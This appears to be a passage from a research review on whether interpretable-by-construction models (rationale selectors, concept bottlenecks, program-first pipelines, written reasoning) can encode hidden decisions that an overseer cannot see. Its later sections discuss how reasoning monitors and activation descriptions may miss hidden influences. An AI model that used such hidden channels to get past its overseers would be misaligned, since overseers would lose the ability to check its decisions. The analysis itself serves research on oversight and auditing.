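If a model favors one label, someone can beat random guessing without looking at the mask by always guessing that label. Suppose half the reviews in a test set are positive and a model is 85 percent accurate. If all its mistakes are negative reviews labeled positive, it outputs "positive" for 65 percent of the reviews, so always guessing "positive" would be right 65 percent of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg don't report how often each model output each label. The 69.1 percent is above even the 65 percent in this example, but FRESH's 54.2 and 52.2 percent on film reviews could come from a slight lean towards one label.

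A mask also shows how long the text is, because it has one entry per word. If negative reviews tended to be longer, the mask would help to predict the label even if the selector had picked words at random. Jacovi and Goldberg designed another experiment to look for codes made of punctuation, but it also helps to check for this. They used a small network to predict the model's label from only the number of words, capital letters, commas, periods, dashes and a few other symbols. They tested it with counts from the selected words and, for comparison, with counts from the full text.

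| Where the counts came from | IMDB | Elec | AG News | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full text | 51.2 | 56.4 | 41.4 | 8.9 |
| Words selected by the 2016 method | 57.8 | 60.4 | 46.8 | – |
| Words selected by the 2019 method | – | – | 47.7 | 9.7 |
| Words selected by FRESH | 52.5 | 57.7 | 43.3 | 12.5 |

On IMDB, review length explains almost none of the mask's accuracy. A network given the full review's length and all its punctuation counts was right only 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for one given the mask. The number of selected words doesn't explain much either, since a network given that number along with other counts was right only 57.8 percent of the time. Most of the signal seems to come from the positions of the selected words, though the two experiments used different kinds of network.

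On AG News, however, the full-text counts gave 41.4 percent, the same as the mask of the 2016 method. Those counts include punctuation and capital letters, which the mask doesn't show, so length alone may do worse than 41.4 percent. But the experiment can't rule out that length accounts for most of the mask's result, or for most of the result with FRESH, whose masks did worse than the full-text counts.

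The counts predicted the label better from the selected words than from the full text in every comparison, by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. A selector that used commas to signal the label would have this effect. A selector that chose words for their relevance might too, because a good rationale for a world news story may consist largely of country names, which begin with capital letters. The smallest gains may also be noise, as the results have no margins of error.

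The positions of the selected words could also predict the label without the selector encoding it in them. People who liked a film might give their verdict in the first sentence, while people who didn't might lead up to it. A selector that only found the verdict would then pick early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones, so its masks would predict the label.

This experiment can't show whether the predictor uses the mask at all. Someone could test that by moving the same selected words to other positions and checking whether the predictor's label changes.

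FRESH's masks revealed less than the 2016 method's on four of the five datasets where both have results. This is only weak support for the argument that training in separate stages reduces the risk that masks act as a code, because FRESH also selects a fixed share of each text, so it can't signal anything by selecting more or fewer words.

### Reading a digit from one pixel

Experiments on images, but not those on text, include a case in which the predictor certainly used a code. Jethani and colleagues trained several models on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They compared two published methods of joint training, L2X and INVASE, with their own method, REAL-X, in which the predictor trains on random extracts. They also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimization procedure and length penalty as REAL-X but with joint training. They scored every selection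 with EVAL-X, an independent evaluator that never trains on a selector's choices.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the whole image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X passed on only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The choice of pixel can carry 9.6 bits, and telling ten digits apart takes only 3.3. The evaluator's accuracy of 11.4 percent is about what it would get by always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images. The selected pixels themselves therefore contained almost no evidence, yet L2X's own predictor was right 96 percent of the time, so it must have used their positions.

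Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X reveals more about the cause, because the two differ mainly in how the predictor is trained. Joint training lowered the score under the evaluator by about 30 percentage points. BASE-X sometimes signaled the digit 1 or 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

INVASE's drop is harder to interpret. It selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, and a selector that always picks the same pixels can't encode the label. Either small variations in the selection encoded the label, or the evaluator, which trains on random halves of the image, performed poorly on this particular set of pixels. Even REAL-X lost 7 points, although its predictor trains in the same way as the evaluator. Its selector presumably chose some extracts that worked only because of its own predictor's errors.

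For each method, Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept accuracy within 5 percent of the whole-image classifier. Only a code can reach such accuracy from one pixel, so this rule selects the settings where a code is most useful. L2X with 50 or 100 pixels might have relied on a code much less.

The main reason not to extend this result to text is that one word can be much more informative than one pixel. A single pixel gives almost no information about which digit an image shows, so a selector limited to one pixel can do well only by encoding the label in its choice of pixel. A selector that picks "disappointed" from a review gets some reward without such a code, because the word itself is evidence of the review's sentiment.

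### How often models leave out the deciding input

The best solution under joint training provably always leaves out control-flow inputs, which only determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues measured how often trained models left them out. Each example in their synthetic data consists of eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of two groups of the others sets the label probabilities. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each method selected the eleventh number, on three datasets that use different groups.

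| Dataset | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.3 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 100.0 |
| Second | 31.2 | 47.2 | 24.5 | 100.0 |
| Third | 61.5 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 100.0 |

The jointly trained models usually left out the control-flow input, which determines which evidence counts. At the theoretical optimum, they would always have left it out. Jethani and colleagues attribute the exceptions in INVASE to incomplete training. L2X has a fixed number of selections instead of a penalty on selections, so it can include the control-flow input at no loss when it has a selection to spare. The worst case in the proofs is therefore a fair guide to the direction in which training pushes a model, but a poor guide to how far the model gets.

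REAL-X had a perfect record, but on the first dataset 10.7 percent of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 percent for BASE-X.

An auditor could easily miss this problem on the same dataset. The independent evaluator was 68.5 percent accurate with BASE-X's selections and 68.6 percent accurate with REAL-X's, even though BASE-X's included the deciding input about a third of the time and REAL-X's always did.

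Puli and colleagues later found that REAL-X also hides control-flow inputs when it can select only one input. On simulated data, its selections matched marginal encoding, in which the selector uses the control-flow input but doesn't show it, for at least 80 percent of examples. On pictures of cats and dogs, where a patch of color determines which animal matters, they matched it for every example. In the simulated test, Puli and colleagues searched directly for the selections that score best under REAL-X's objective, so poor training can't explain that result. In the pictures, the color is left out because it predicts the label less well on its own than the animal does.

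### Chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues also used 5,600 real chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. Each method selected small square patches of the image. A classifier given the whole image was 78.0 percent accurate. L2X was 75.0 percent accurate with its own predictor but 54.0 percent with the evaluator, and BASE-X fell from 74.3 to 51.7 percent. The test set had only 300 images, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so neither evaluator score is clearly better than chance. REAL-X was more accurate than both with the evaluator.

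Two radiologists then compared the selections on 50 of the X-rays, without being told the order of the methods. For each X-ray, they ranked the four selections by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, with 1 as the best rank.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 2.85 |
| L2X | 3.57 |

REAL-X ranked first almost every time. Its patches tended to lie along the edges of the heart, where a doctor would look, while the jointly trained methods often left those edges out. The ranking is good evidence that a model can reach a respectable accuracy from patches that specialists find of little use, but weaker evidence of why. Jethani and colleagues matched the methods on accuracy but not on the number of patches, and a selection that shows more of the X-ray will tend to rank higher. A radiologist also couldn't tell from a sensible selection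 whether the selector had already made the diagnosis.

### Small edits that move the highlight

Zheng and colleagues asked whether people can follow what a trained selector does. They trained one model with the 2016 method and one with the 2019 method, on single-sentence film reviews with five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. The models selected roughly a quarter of the words and were 43.3 and 47.3 percent accurate.

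A program then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym, such as "author" for "writer". The language model BERT generated 30 words that would fit the sentence, and the program used a dictionary of synonyms to reject those unrelated to the original. Five graduate students checked 100 of the edits. They judged that 91 kept the same sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

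Zheng and colleagues counted how many words entered or left the rationale after each edit.

| Words whose selection changed | 2016 method | 2019 method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 66.5% |
| One | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Two | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Three or more | 0.1% | 1.2% |

A harmless edit changed the rationale 22.6 percent of the time in one model and 33.5 percent in the other. In the 2016 model, 78.3 percent of the changes were at the edited word itself, where a change is easy to understand, compared with only 29.6 percent in the 2019 model. The 2019 model's other changes were often five or more words away from the edit, and Zheng and colleagues found no clear connection between those words and the edit.

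The figure for the 2019 model may be somewhat inflated. Its selector gives each word a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the numbers that represent the word by it. Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected if its value was above zero, so a word whose value rose from zero to barely above it counted as a change. The graded values also give the selector more ways to pass on information than a mask of ones and zeros would, and a user who sees only the highlighted words can't see those values.

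The 2016 model's selector was steadier about adjectives, which is reassuring because they carry most of the opinion in a review. Adjectives made up 30.6 percent of the words it selected, but only 20.6 percent of the words whose selection changed. Adverbs looked steadier still, but that may be because the program never edited them, and most changes in this model happened at the edited word.

These results do not show that a selector had made a hidden decision. If a review calls a film both "moving" and "tender", a selector with room for only one of them may switch after a trivial edit, because either word supports the label. A model with a completely hidden decision can also be perfectly stable. In Zheng and colleagues' own counting model, an edit that does not change the label can never change which positions the selector picks, so the model would have scored 100 percent for stability in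 this experiment.

Zheng and colleagues also left out every edit that changed the model's label, because they wanted cases in which the rationale ought to stay the same. Their count therefore excludes the cases that would indicate a dominant selector, in which an edit to an unselected word changes both the highlight and the label, as when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran".

The experiment does bear on the stricter standard of Oosterhuis and colleagues, under which editing an unselected word should never change the mask. The selector failed that standard whenever such an edit changed the mask. The 2019 model probably failed it often, though the published percentages don't separate edits to selected words from edits to unselected ones.

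### Whether people can predict the selector

In the same work, graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of what a model had selected before and after an edit. Each student then answered 20 questions. Each question showed a pair of sentences twice, with different highlights, and the student had to say which set of highlights was real. Together they were right 45 times out of 80, or 56 percent.

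Zheng and colleagues describe this as the level of random guessing, and it could be, since people who guessed every time would get 45 or more of the 80 answers right about one time in six. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 67 percent, so the students may also have understood something. The true uncertainty is larger, because only four people took part, giving 20 answers each, and one person's answers are likely to resemble one another.

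Ten examples are also not much to learn from, and a developer who works with a model for months might do better. The study supports only the claim that people don't learn a selector's habits quickly, even when they know how such models work. Some participants looked for rules about grammar or unusual words, and others reported "lots of guessing".

### Rationales written by a language model

The most recent of these experiments on text uses a much larger model. Puli and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama 3 label film reviews and list the words that were important for the label. They generated 10,000 reviews from the template used for the earlier example of the "resplendent" day and the "hollow" film, in which the ending determines which adjective describes the film.

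When that example ended with "that is it", Llama 3 listed only "hollow". When it ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", Llama 3 listed "resplendent". It had evidently used the ending to choose the adjective but didn't list the ending either time. The same thing happened in more than 70 percent of the data.

Puli and colleagues confirmed the encoding with STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score. They used the 8,136 reviews that had one of the five most common selections. EVAL-X was −0.497 and the measured encoding was 0.114, so with their penalty of 20 the score is

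$$-0.497 - 20 \times 0.114 \approx -2.78.$$

Any score below −0.69 indicates encoding here. The result holds for any penalty above about 1.7. It is also fairly robust to estimation error. At a penalty of 20, the true amount of encoding would have to be less than a tenth of the measured amount for the score to rise above −0.69.

It is less clear what the result shows about Llama 3, because the prompt gave conflicting instructions. It told the model to select "as few words as possible" but also to include all the words it had looked at. A model that followed the first instruction would drop the ending, since the adjective is the shortest answer that makes sense. The request for brevity may have acted much like the length penalty in joint training, which also favors leaving out the input that decides between the others. The prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking and gave worked examples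 that explained the role of the ending, so omitting the ending hardly concealed its role. A prompt that asked only for completeness might have given a different result.

Llama 3 was also not a select-then-predict model in this test, because it wrote both the label and the list of words, and no separate predictor had to work from the list alone. The templates are artificial, since few real reviews end by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. Still, the experiment shows that a selector can leave a control-flow input out of its list even without being trained together with a predictor.

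### Codes in scores that nobody trained to carry them

FRESH doesn't train its selector and predictor together either, but it picks words using scores from a classifier that has read the full text. Puli and colleagues give a reason to worry about these scores. They construct a small attention model with three inputs, where the third determines which of the other two matters, and set its parameters by hand so that it puts almost all its weight on the one that matters. Highlighting the input with the highest weight then leaves out the third, so the highlight encodes.

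Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, looked for something similar in trained networks. They tested twelve post-hoc methods that score inputs by importance, on artificial data where they knew which inputs mattered. Each example is a row of eight or twelve inputs. Most feed into logical operations, such as an AND that is true only if all its inputs are true. The rest have no effect on the label and serve as a baseline. A good method should never score a baseline input above an input that the label depends on.

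They trained image-style networks and transformers on the data and focused on those that classified every held-out example correctly. For each method, they blanked the low-scoring inputs and trained a new network on what was left. This resembles FRESH, but they set the cutoff separately for each example, so the number of remaining inputs could vary and itself carry information. FRESH prevents this by keeping a fixed share of each text. They trained 33,600 networks across all the variations.

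All twelve methods sometimes scored a useless input above a necessary one. Yet the new networks were often more accurate than the remaining inputs should have allowed. Part of this extra accuracy came from guessing, since an AND with two missing inputs is more likely to be false than true. Such guesses could account for most of the extra accuracy when the label came from a final AND or OR, but not when it came from an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true.

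A more specific test compared examples whose relevant inputs looked identical after the blanking. The new network sometimes gave two such examples different labels that both matched the original network's. The examples could differ only in the useless inputs, whose values are unrelated to the label, so the new network had presumably learned from the pattern of blanks among those inputs.

On the simpler data, five of the methods rarely did this, but on the hardest task, an exclusive or with four possible values for each input, all the methods did it consistently. Schwenke and Atzmueller say the cause is still unclear. Their networks didn't process text, so we can't infer from their experiment how large the effect is in FRESH. The masks that Jacovi and Goldberg took from FRESH predicted its labels between 2 and 10 points better than random guessing, which suggests that any such leak was small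 on those datasets.

### How common hidden decisions are in text models

The best-supported conclusion is that a model's choice of inputs can encode the answer, and that ordinary joint training can lead a model to encode it this way. The one-pixel digit classifier alone establishes both. It is also fairly clear that trained models leave out inputs that determined what they selected, since this happened with synthetic data, images and Llama 3's lists of words.

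The evidence is weaker for select-then-predict models of text. The IMDB masks contained information about the label that text length doesn't explain, but a code isn't needed to explain it either. Liu and colleagues' experiments with planted codes and attacks on trained predictors provide stronger evidence, because they show that a text predictor will keep using a meaningless pattern once it has learned one. They don't show how often a selector has already determined the label before it picks the words.

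The mask experiment can't supply that number. Suppose that the 2016 model signaled its label perfectly through the mask in some share $f$ of the IMDB reviews, and that the masks of the other reviews said nothing about the label. The network that read the masks would then be right with probability

$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f) = 0.691,$$

which gives a share of about 38 percent. But the true share could be zero, if the selector only picked verdicts from different parts of positive and negative reviews. It could also be far higher, because a selector that uses "Iran" to choose between "disappointed" and "interesting" need not leave any trace in the positions.

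A few changes to Zheng and colleagues' method would give a better estimate. Instead of substituting synonyms, the program could swap words that shouldn't affect the opinion, such as one country or actor for another. Among the edits that changed the label, it would count those where neither the old highlight nor the new one included the edited word. This would measure how often a word the user can't see changes the label of a real review. The count would miss selectors that react only to several words at once, and it would include some that never chose a label in advance.

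## What this means for safety proposals built on interpretable models

Several proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on the same kind of guarantee as a rationale. One part of the system, the producer, reads everything and writes an intermediate step that people can read. Another part, the consumer, acts on that step. With $g$ for the producer, $f$ for the consumer and $z$ for the readable step,

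$$z = g(x), \qquad \text{output} = f(z).$$

An overseer (a person or a monitoring program) reads $z$ and stops the system if something looks wrong. The argument for safety is that the output depends on $z$ alone, so nothing can influence the output without the overseer seeing it.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. As with rationales, the producer has read the whole input, so a part the overseer never sees can affect what it writes, as "Iran" did in the film review.

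A faithful-by-construction architecture provides assurance about the component that uses the rationale, but not about the component that produces it. In many designs, the component that uses the rationale also has access to information beyond what the overseer reads.

| Design | Producer | Readable step | Consumer | What else the consumer can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select-then-predict model | Selector | Selected words | Predictor | The positions of the words |
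| Concept bottleneck model | Concept encoder | A list of concepts | Label predictor | The exact score of each concept |
| Select-first pipeline | Language model | Selected passages | Language model | Knowledge from its training |
| Program-first pipeline | Language model | A program | Program interpreter | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | Language model | Text before the answer | The same language model | The whole input |

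### Models that are readable throughout

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least on tabular data with meaningful columns. One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using a few rules about age, sex and earlier offenses. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and anyone can apply it by hand.

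The defendant's age goes straight into that list of rules, so a reader can work out what the model would output for any defendant and which facts would change it. When the input is a photograph or a long document, something, usually a neural network, first has to turn it into items that a rule can use. The rules applied to those items may be simple, but Rudin's argument covers only the rules, not the step that produces their inputs.

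Newer advocates put more weight on human supervision. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call such models promising for high-risk uses like medicine because a person can inspect and correct the intermediate step, though most of the paper is about how that can go wrong.

### How concept scores leak

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder scores the input, often from 0 to 1, on each concept in a fixed list, such as "black wings" for a photograph of a bird. A label predictor then computes the label from these scores. People have marked the correct concepts in the training data, so the encoder, unlike most selectors, learns from examples of what its output should mean. An expert who spots a wrong score can correct it and rerun the predictor, which is called an intervention.

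The main problem is leakage, which occurs when a score carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy. Its concepts describe the tissue sample, for example the tumor's grade, or how aggressive it looks under the microscope. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the encoder can pick up signs of that, training rewards it for including them in the scores it already produces. The numbers here are invented:

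| Patient | Score for "high grade" | Has the cancer spread? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | No | Surgery |
| B | 0.98 | Yes | Drug treatment |

Both tumors are high-grade and both scores round to "yes", so the encoder gets the concept right both times. A doctor sees the same explanation for two different recommendations. If the doctor confirms patient A's grade by setting the score to 1, the recommendation switches to drug treatment, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patient. This is another form of encoding. A score with several decimal places can hold far more than the one bit a yes-or-no label needs.

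Parisini and colleagues found leakage that accuracy figures did not show. They trained two models on artificial images of three-dimensional shapes, and both were 100 percent accurate on the concepts and on the final label. They then replaced every predicted score with the correct concept. One model still got every label right, matching a predictor trained on the correct concepts. The other was right only about a third of the time, 67.4 percentage points below that predictor. The two models differed in how heavily training had weighted the concepts relative to the label.

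The training procedure matters here, as it does for rationales. Besides training the encoder and predictor jointly, developers can train them sequentially or independently. In sequential training, the encoder learns the concepts first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores. In independent training, the predictor learns only from the concepts that people marked. Parisini and colleagues note that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. FRESH may have the same problem, since it trains its two parts in the same order.

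According to Parisini and colleagues, independent training with scores rounded to 0 or 1 prevents leakage by construction. Rounding may not be enough without independent training, because the encoder's mistakes can still carry information to a predictor trained on them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports weaker leakage, but still some, when concept scores are 0 or 1.

Preventing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from a set of bird photographs and trained a predictor on the correct values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from 100 to 83.6 percent, and on images of skin lesions it fell from 99.9 to 84.0 percent. A model can recover some of that accuracy by leaking, which is why leakage was worse with incomplete lists in 14 of their 15 comparisons.

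### A remedy for leakage and a defence of it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. The paper's method adds a network that tries to predict the score from the concept alone, and a penalty that grows with the network's error. In the biopsy example, this network would receive "high grade" for both patients, so it couldn't predict 0.93 for one and 0.98 for the other. The encoder can avoid the penalty only by giving both patients the same score.

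They measured leakage by estimating how much the model's internal scores reduced uncertainty about factors missing from the list of concepts, beyond what the concepts themselves explain.

| Dataset | Ordinary model: leakage | Ordinary model: accuracy | Strictest remedy: leakage | Strictest remedy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of a robot arm and objects) | 28.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
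| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 77.6% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 73.8% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary model appeared to classify objects almost perfectly from its concepts, but most of its accuracy came from information outside those concepts. With Almudévar and colleagues' method, which is meant to remove this leakage, accuracy fell to a quarter. They say the drop shouldn't count against the method, since the lost accuracy had depended on leakage. That is reasonable if the aim is a truthful explanation, though nobody would use a classifier that inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the method hardly worked, and they concede that removing all the extra information from more varied images remains difficult.

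Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model can't reliably identify reptiles from a list that omits "scales". Forbidding leakage in such cases reduces accuracy and still leaves the explanation incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict well when an expert has supplied all the concepts, so that the expert's corrections still help even if the concept scores leak.

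However, a model can respond well to corrections and still base its labels on something else. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a long list of numbers instead of one score. Removing up to 90 percent of the concepts before training barely changes these models' accuracy on the bird photographs. Some of these models also respond better to corrections the more they leak. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a bad response to corrections as proof of leakage, but they don't rule out leakage when the response is good.

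Espinosa Zarlenga's position suits a doctor who wants an accurate tool that accepts corrections. It doesn't help someone who needs to show that a decision rested on the listed concepts, because leakage makes that claim false. A developer could at least put the extra information in a separate, labeled channel, as Almudévar and colleagues suggest for future work. An auditor could then blank the channel and count how many predicted labels change. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another check, in which the predictor receives only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If the predictor still does better than chance, the concept scores must contain other information.

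Even a model with no leakage doesn't explain how its encoder detects concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga cites evidence that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's own features. It might detect "black wings" partly from the landscapes where black-winged birds live. The predictor would still use the concept faithfully, but the concept label would depend partly on the background.

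### Selecting passages or writing a program first

Language models have made it easy to build similar pipelines without training a new network. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues have a language model select passages from source documents, group them into a plan, and then write each sentence from the passages assigned to it. This is a good defence against invented facts, because a reader can check a sentence against a few lines instead of searching whole documents.

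A faithful-by-construction rationale doesn't protect the reader from a slanted selection. Suppose ten reports test a drug, and only two find a benefit. If the model selects passages only from those two, it can write an answer in which every sentence is accurately supported, and a reader who checks each sentence will find no error. The reader would need to know why the model left out the other eight reports, and the selecting step doesn't explain that.

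The guarantee also requires the writing step to receive only the selected passages, not the full documents with those passages marked. Even then, a language model can draw on its own knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which language models kept predicting a text's sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed it. A model asked about a famous drug might give the same answer with any passages or none, so the selected passages are not necessarily the basis of its answer, even when they are all it receives from the documents.

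A program-first pipeline avoids this second problem. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues have a language model translate a question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter runs to get the answer. The interpreter has no access to the question and follows fixed, published rules. It wasn't trained with the language model, so the two can't have developed a private code. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque.

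That step can determine the answer. For example, a lender might reject anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 35 percent of income. An applicant pays 900 dollars a month and earns 2,400 dollars in wages plus 600 in overtime. The payments are 37.5 percent of wages alone but 30 percent of wages and overtime combined, and the lender's policy doesn't say whether overtime counts.

| Calculation in the program | Result | Decision |
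|---|---|---|
| 900 / (2,400 + 600) | 30% | Approve |
| 900 / 2,400 | 37.5% | Reject |

A program that counts overtime and one that leaves it out are both fair readings of the policy, and the interpreter runs both correctly. If the language model tends to count overtime for applicants of one nationality and leave it out for those of another, then nationality affects the decision without appearing in the program. An auditor can't detect this by reading one program at a time, but can by changing only the nationality in an application and comparing the two resulting programs.

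The program still helps the rejected applicant, who can see that the lender ignored their overtime and object to that. Closing gaps in the policy also leaves the producer less room to make such a choice.

### Reasoning that the model writes before answering

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some safety proposals rely on people or other models to monitor this text. It looks like another readable intermediate step, but the comparison with rationales is weaker here because the model can still read the input while it answers. With $z$ for the written reasoning,

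$$\text{output} = f(x, z).$$

The same reasoning can now lead to different answers for different inputs, so the architecture doesn't guarantee even that the consumer bases its answer on the reasoning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarize experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In other experiments, a misleading hint in the prompt changed the answer, but the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

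A developer could restore the guarantee by having a second model answer from the reasoning alone. But written reasoning usually ends with its conclusion, so the second model would only have to copy it. The guarantee would hold but would reveal almost nothing about how the first model reached that conclusion.

Reasoning and explanations can still be informative without a guarantee of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how informative they are. They asked 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer about a similar patient. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features.

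Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the explanation. If the predictions are right 80 percent of the time without it and 84 percent with it, the explanation has removed 4 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 20 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent over 7,000 pairs of questions. They reached the same conclusion using the models' reasoning instead of the explanations. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

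Herrewijnen and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models often give coherent but misleading reasons. Mayne and colleagues' results count against the first objection, since a model with no information about its own decisions shouldn't explain them better than a stronger outside model does.

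Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize tests that delete words, because the altered text may look unnatural and models sometimes react to a missing comma. Using real records avoids much of that problem. But Mayne and colleagues took only one answer from each model per question. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some apparent failures of explanation may be random variation.

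The failures Mayne and colleagues found matter more to a safety argument than the average gain. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The pedestrians' sex had affected the decision but was missing from the explanation, much like "Iran" in the film review.

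Explanations that are informative on average can help a developer understand a model's habits. They are weaker evidence that a monitor would notice a particular dangerous influence, because that influence might occur only in the cases where the explanation fails. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that such explanations aren't enough by themselves when a model acts autonomously and the stakes are high.

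### Descriptions of a model's internal state

If the written text may leave something out, an overseer could try to read the producer's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, developed at Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation (a list of numbers from inside the model under study) and describes it in English. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

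This method jointly trains two parts with a readable step between them, which raises the familiar worry that they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they first trained both parts on ordinary summaries and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, and found little sign of any.

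Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to recover the activation. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for reconstruction, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise describes cases in which a claim is false but reconstruction still depends on its wording.

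According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an earlier system by Chalnev produced descriptions specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Yet simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

Defenders can point to practical successes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another test, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference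 to the model's internal state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of a model's activations can also reveal things the model fails to report. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. They also reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by rewarding true ones near the end of training, but giving this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

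The tool did less well on the test most relevant to hidden decisions. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model a misleading hint and tested whether the tool's descriptions revealed that the hint had changed the model's answer. They also ran the model without the hint to establish whether the answer had changed. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that such tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

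Both sides agree that these descriptions provide hypotheses that need independent checks. Šekrst and Geld add that these checks are hardest for hidden goals and deception, where nobody knows the true answer. They also warn that a regulator might take the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong. A description that mentions nationality gives an auditor of the lending model good reason to test whether nationality affects its decisions, but the auditor should run that test even if no description mentions it.

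### What a safety argument can claim

If the consumer in a pipeline receives only the readable step, the developer can claim, as with rationales, that the consumer received nothing else from the input. The developer can't claim even this for written reasoning. In both cases, claiming that the readable step contains everything that influenced the output also requires evidence about the producer.

The best such evidence is that the producer never had the information. If the lender deletes nationality from the application before the language model reads it, the model can't use nationality directly, although an address or a surname may reveal it. If the producer needs the whole input, the developer can limit what it learns about the task or how freely it writes the step. Parisini and colleagues recommend first checking whether the correct concepts are enough to predict the label, and advise against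 using a concept-based model for that task if they aren't and nobody can supply more.

The developer should also show that the consumer didn't learn to read a code. Experience with concept models suggests that the consumer should learn from material the producer didn't write, such as human annotations or random extracts. A fixed interpreter meets this requirement without any training. But separate training isn't enough, because the producer can still choose ordinary evidence for a hidden reason.

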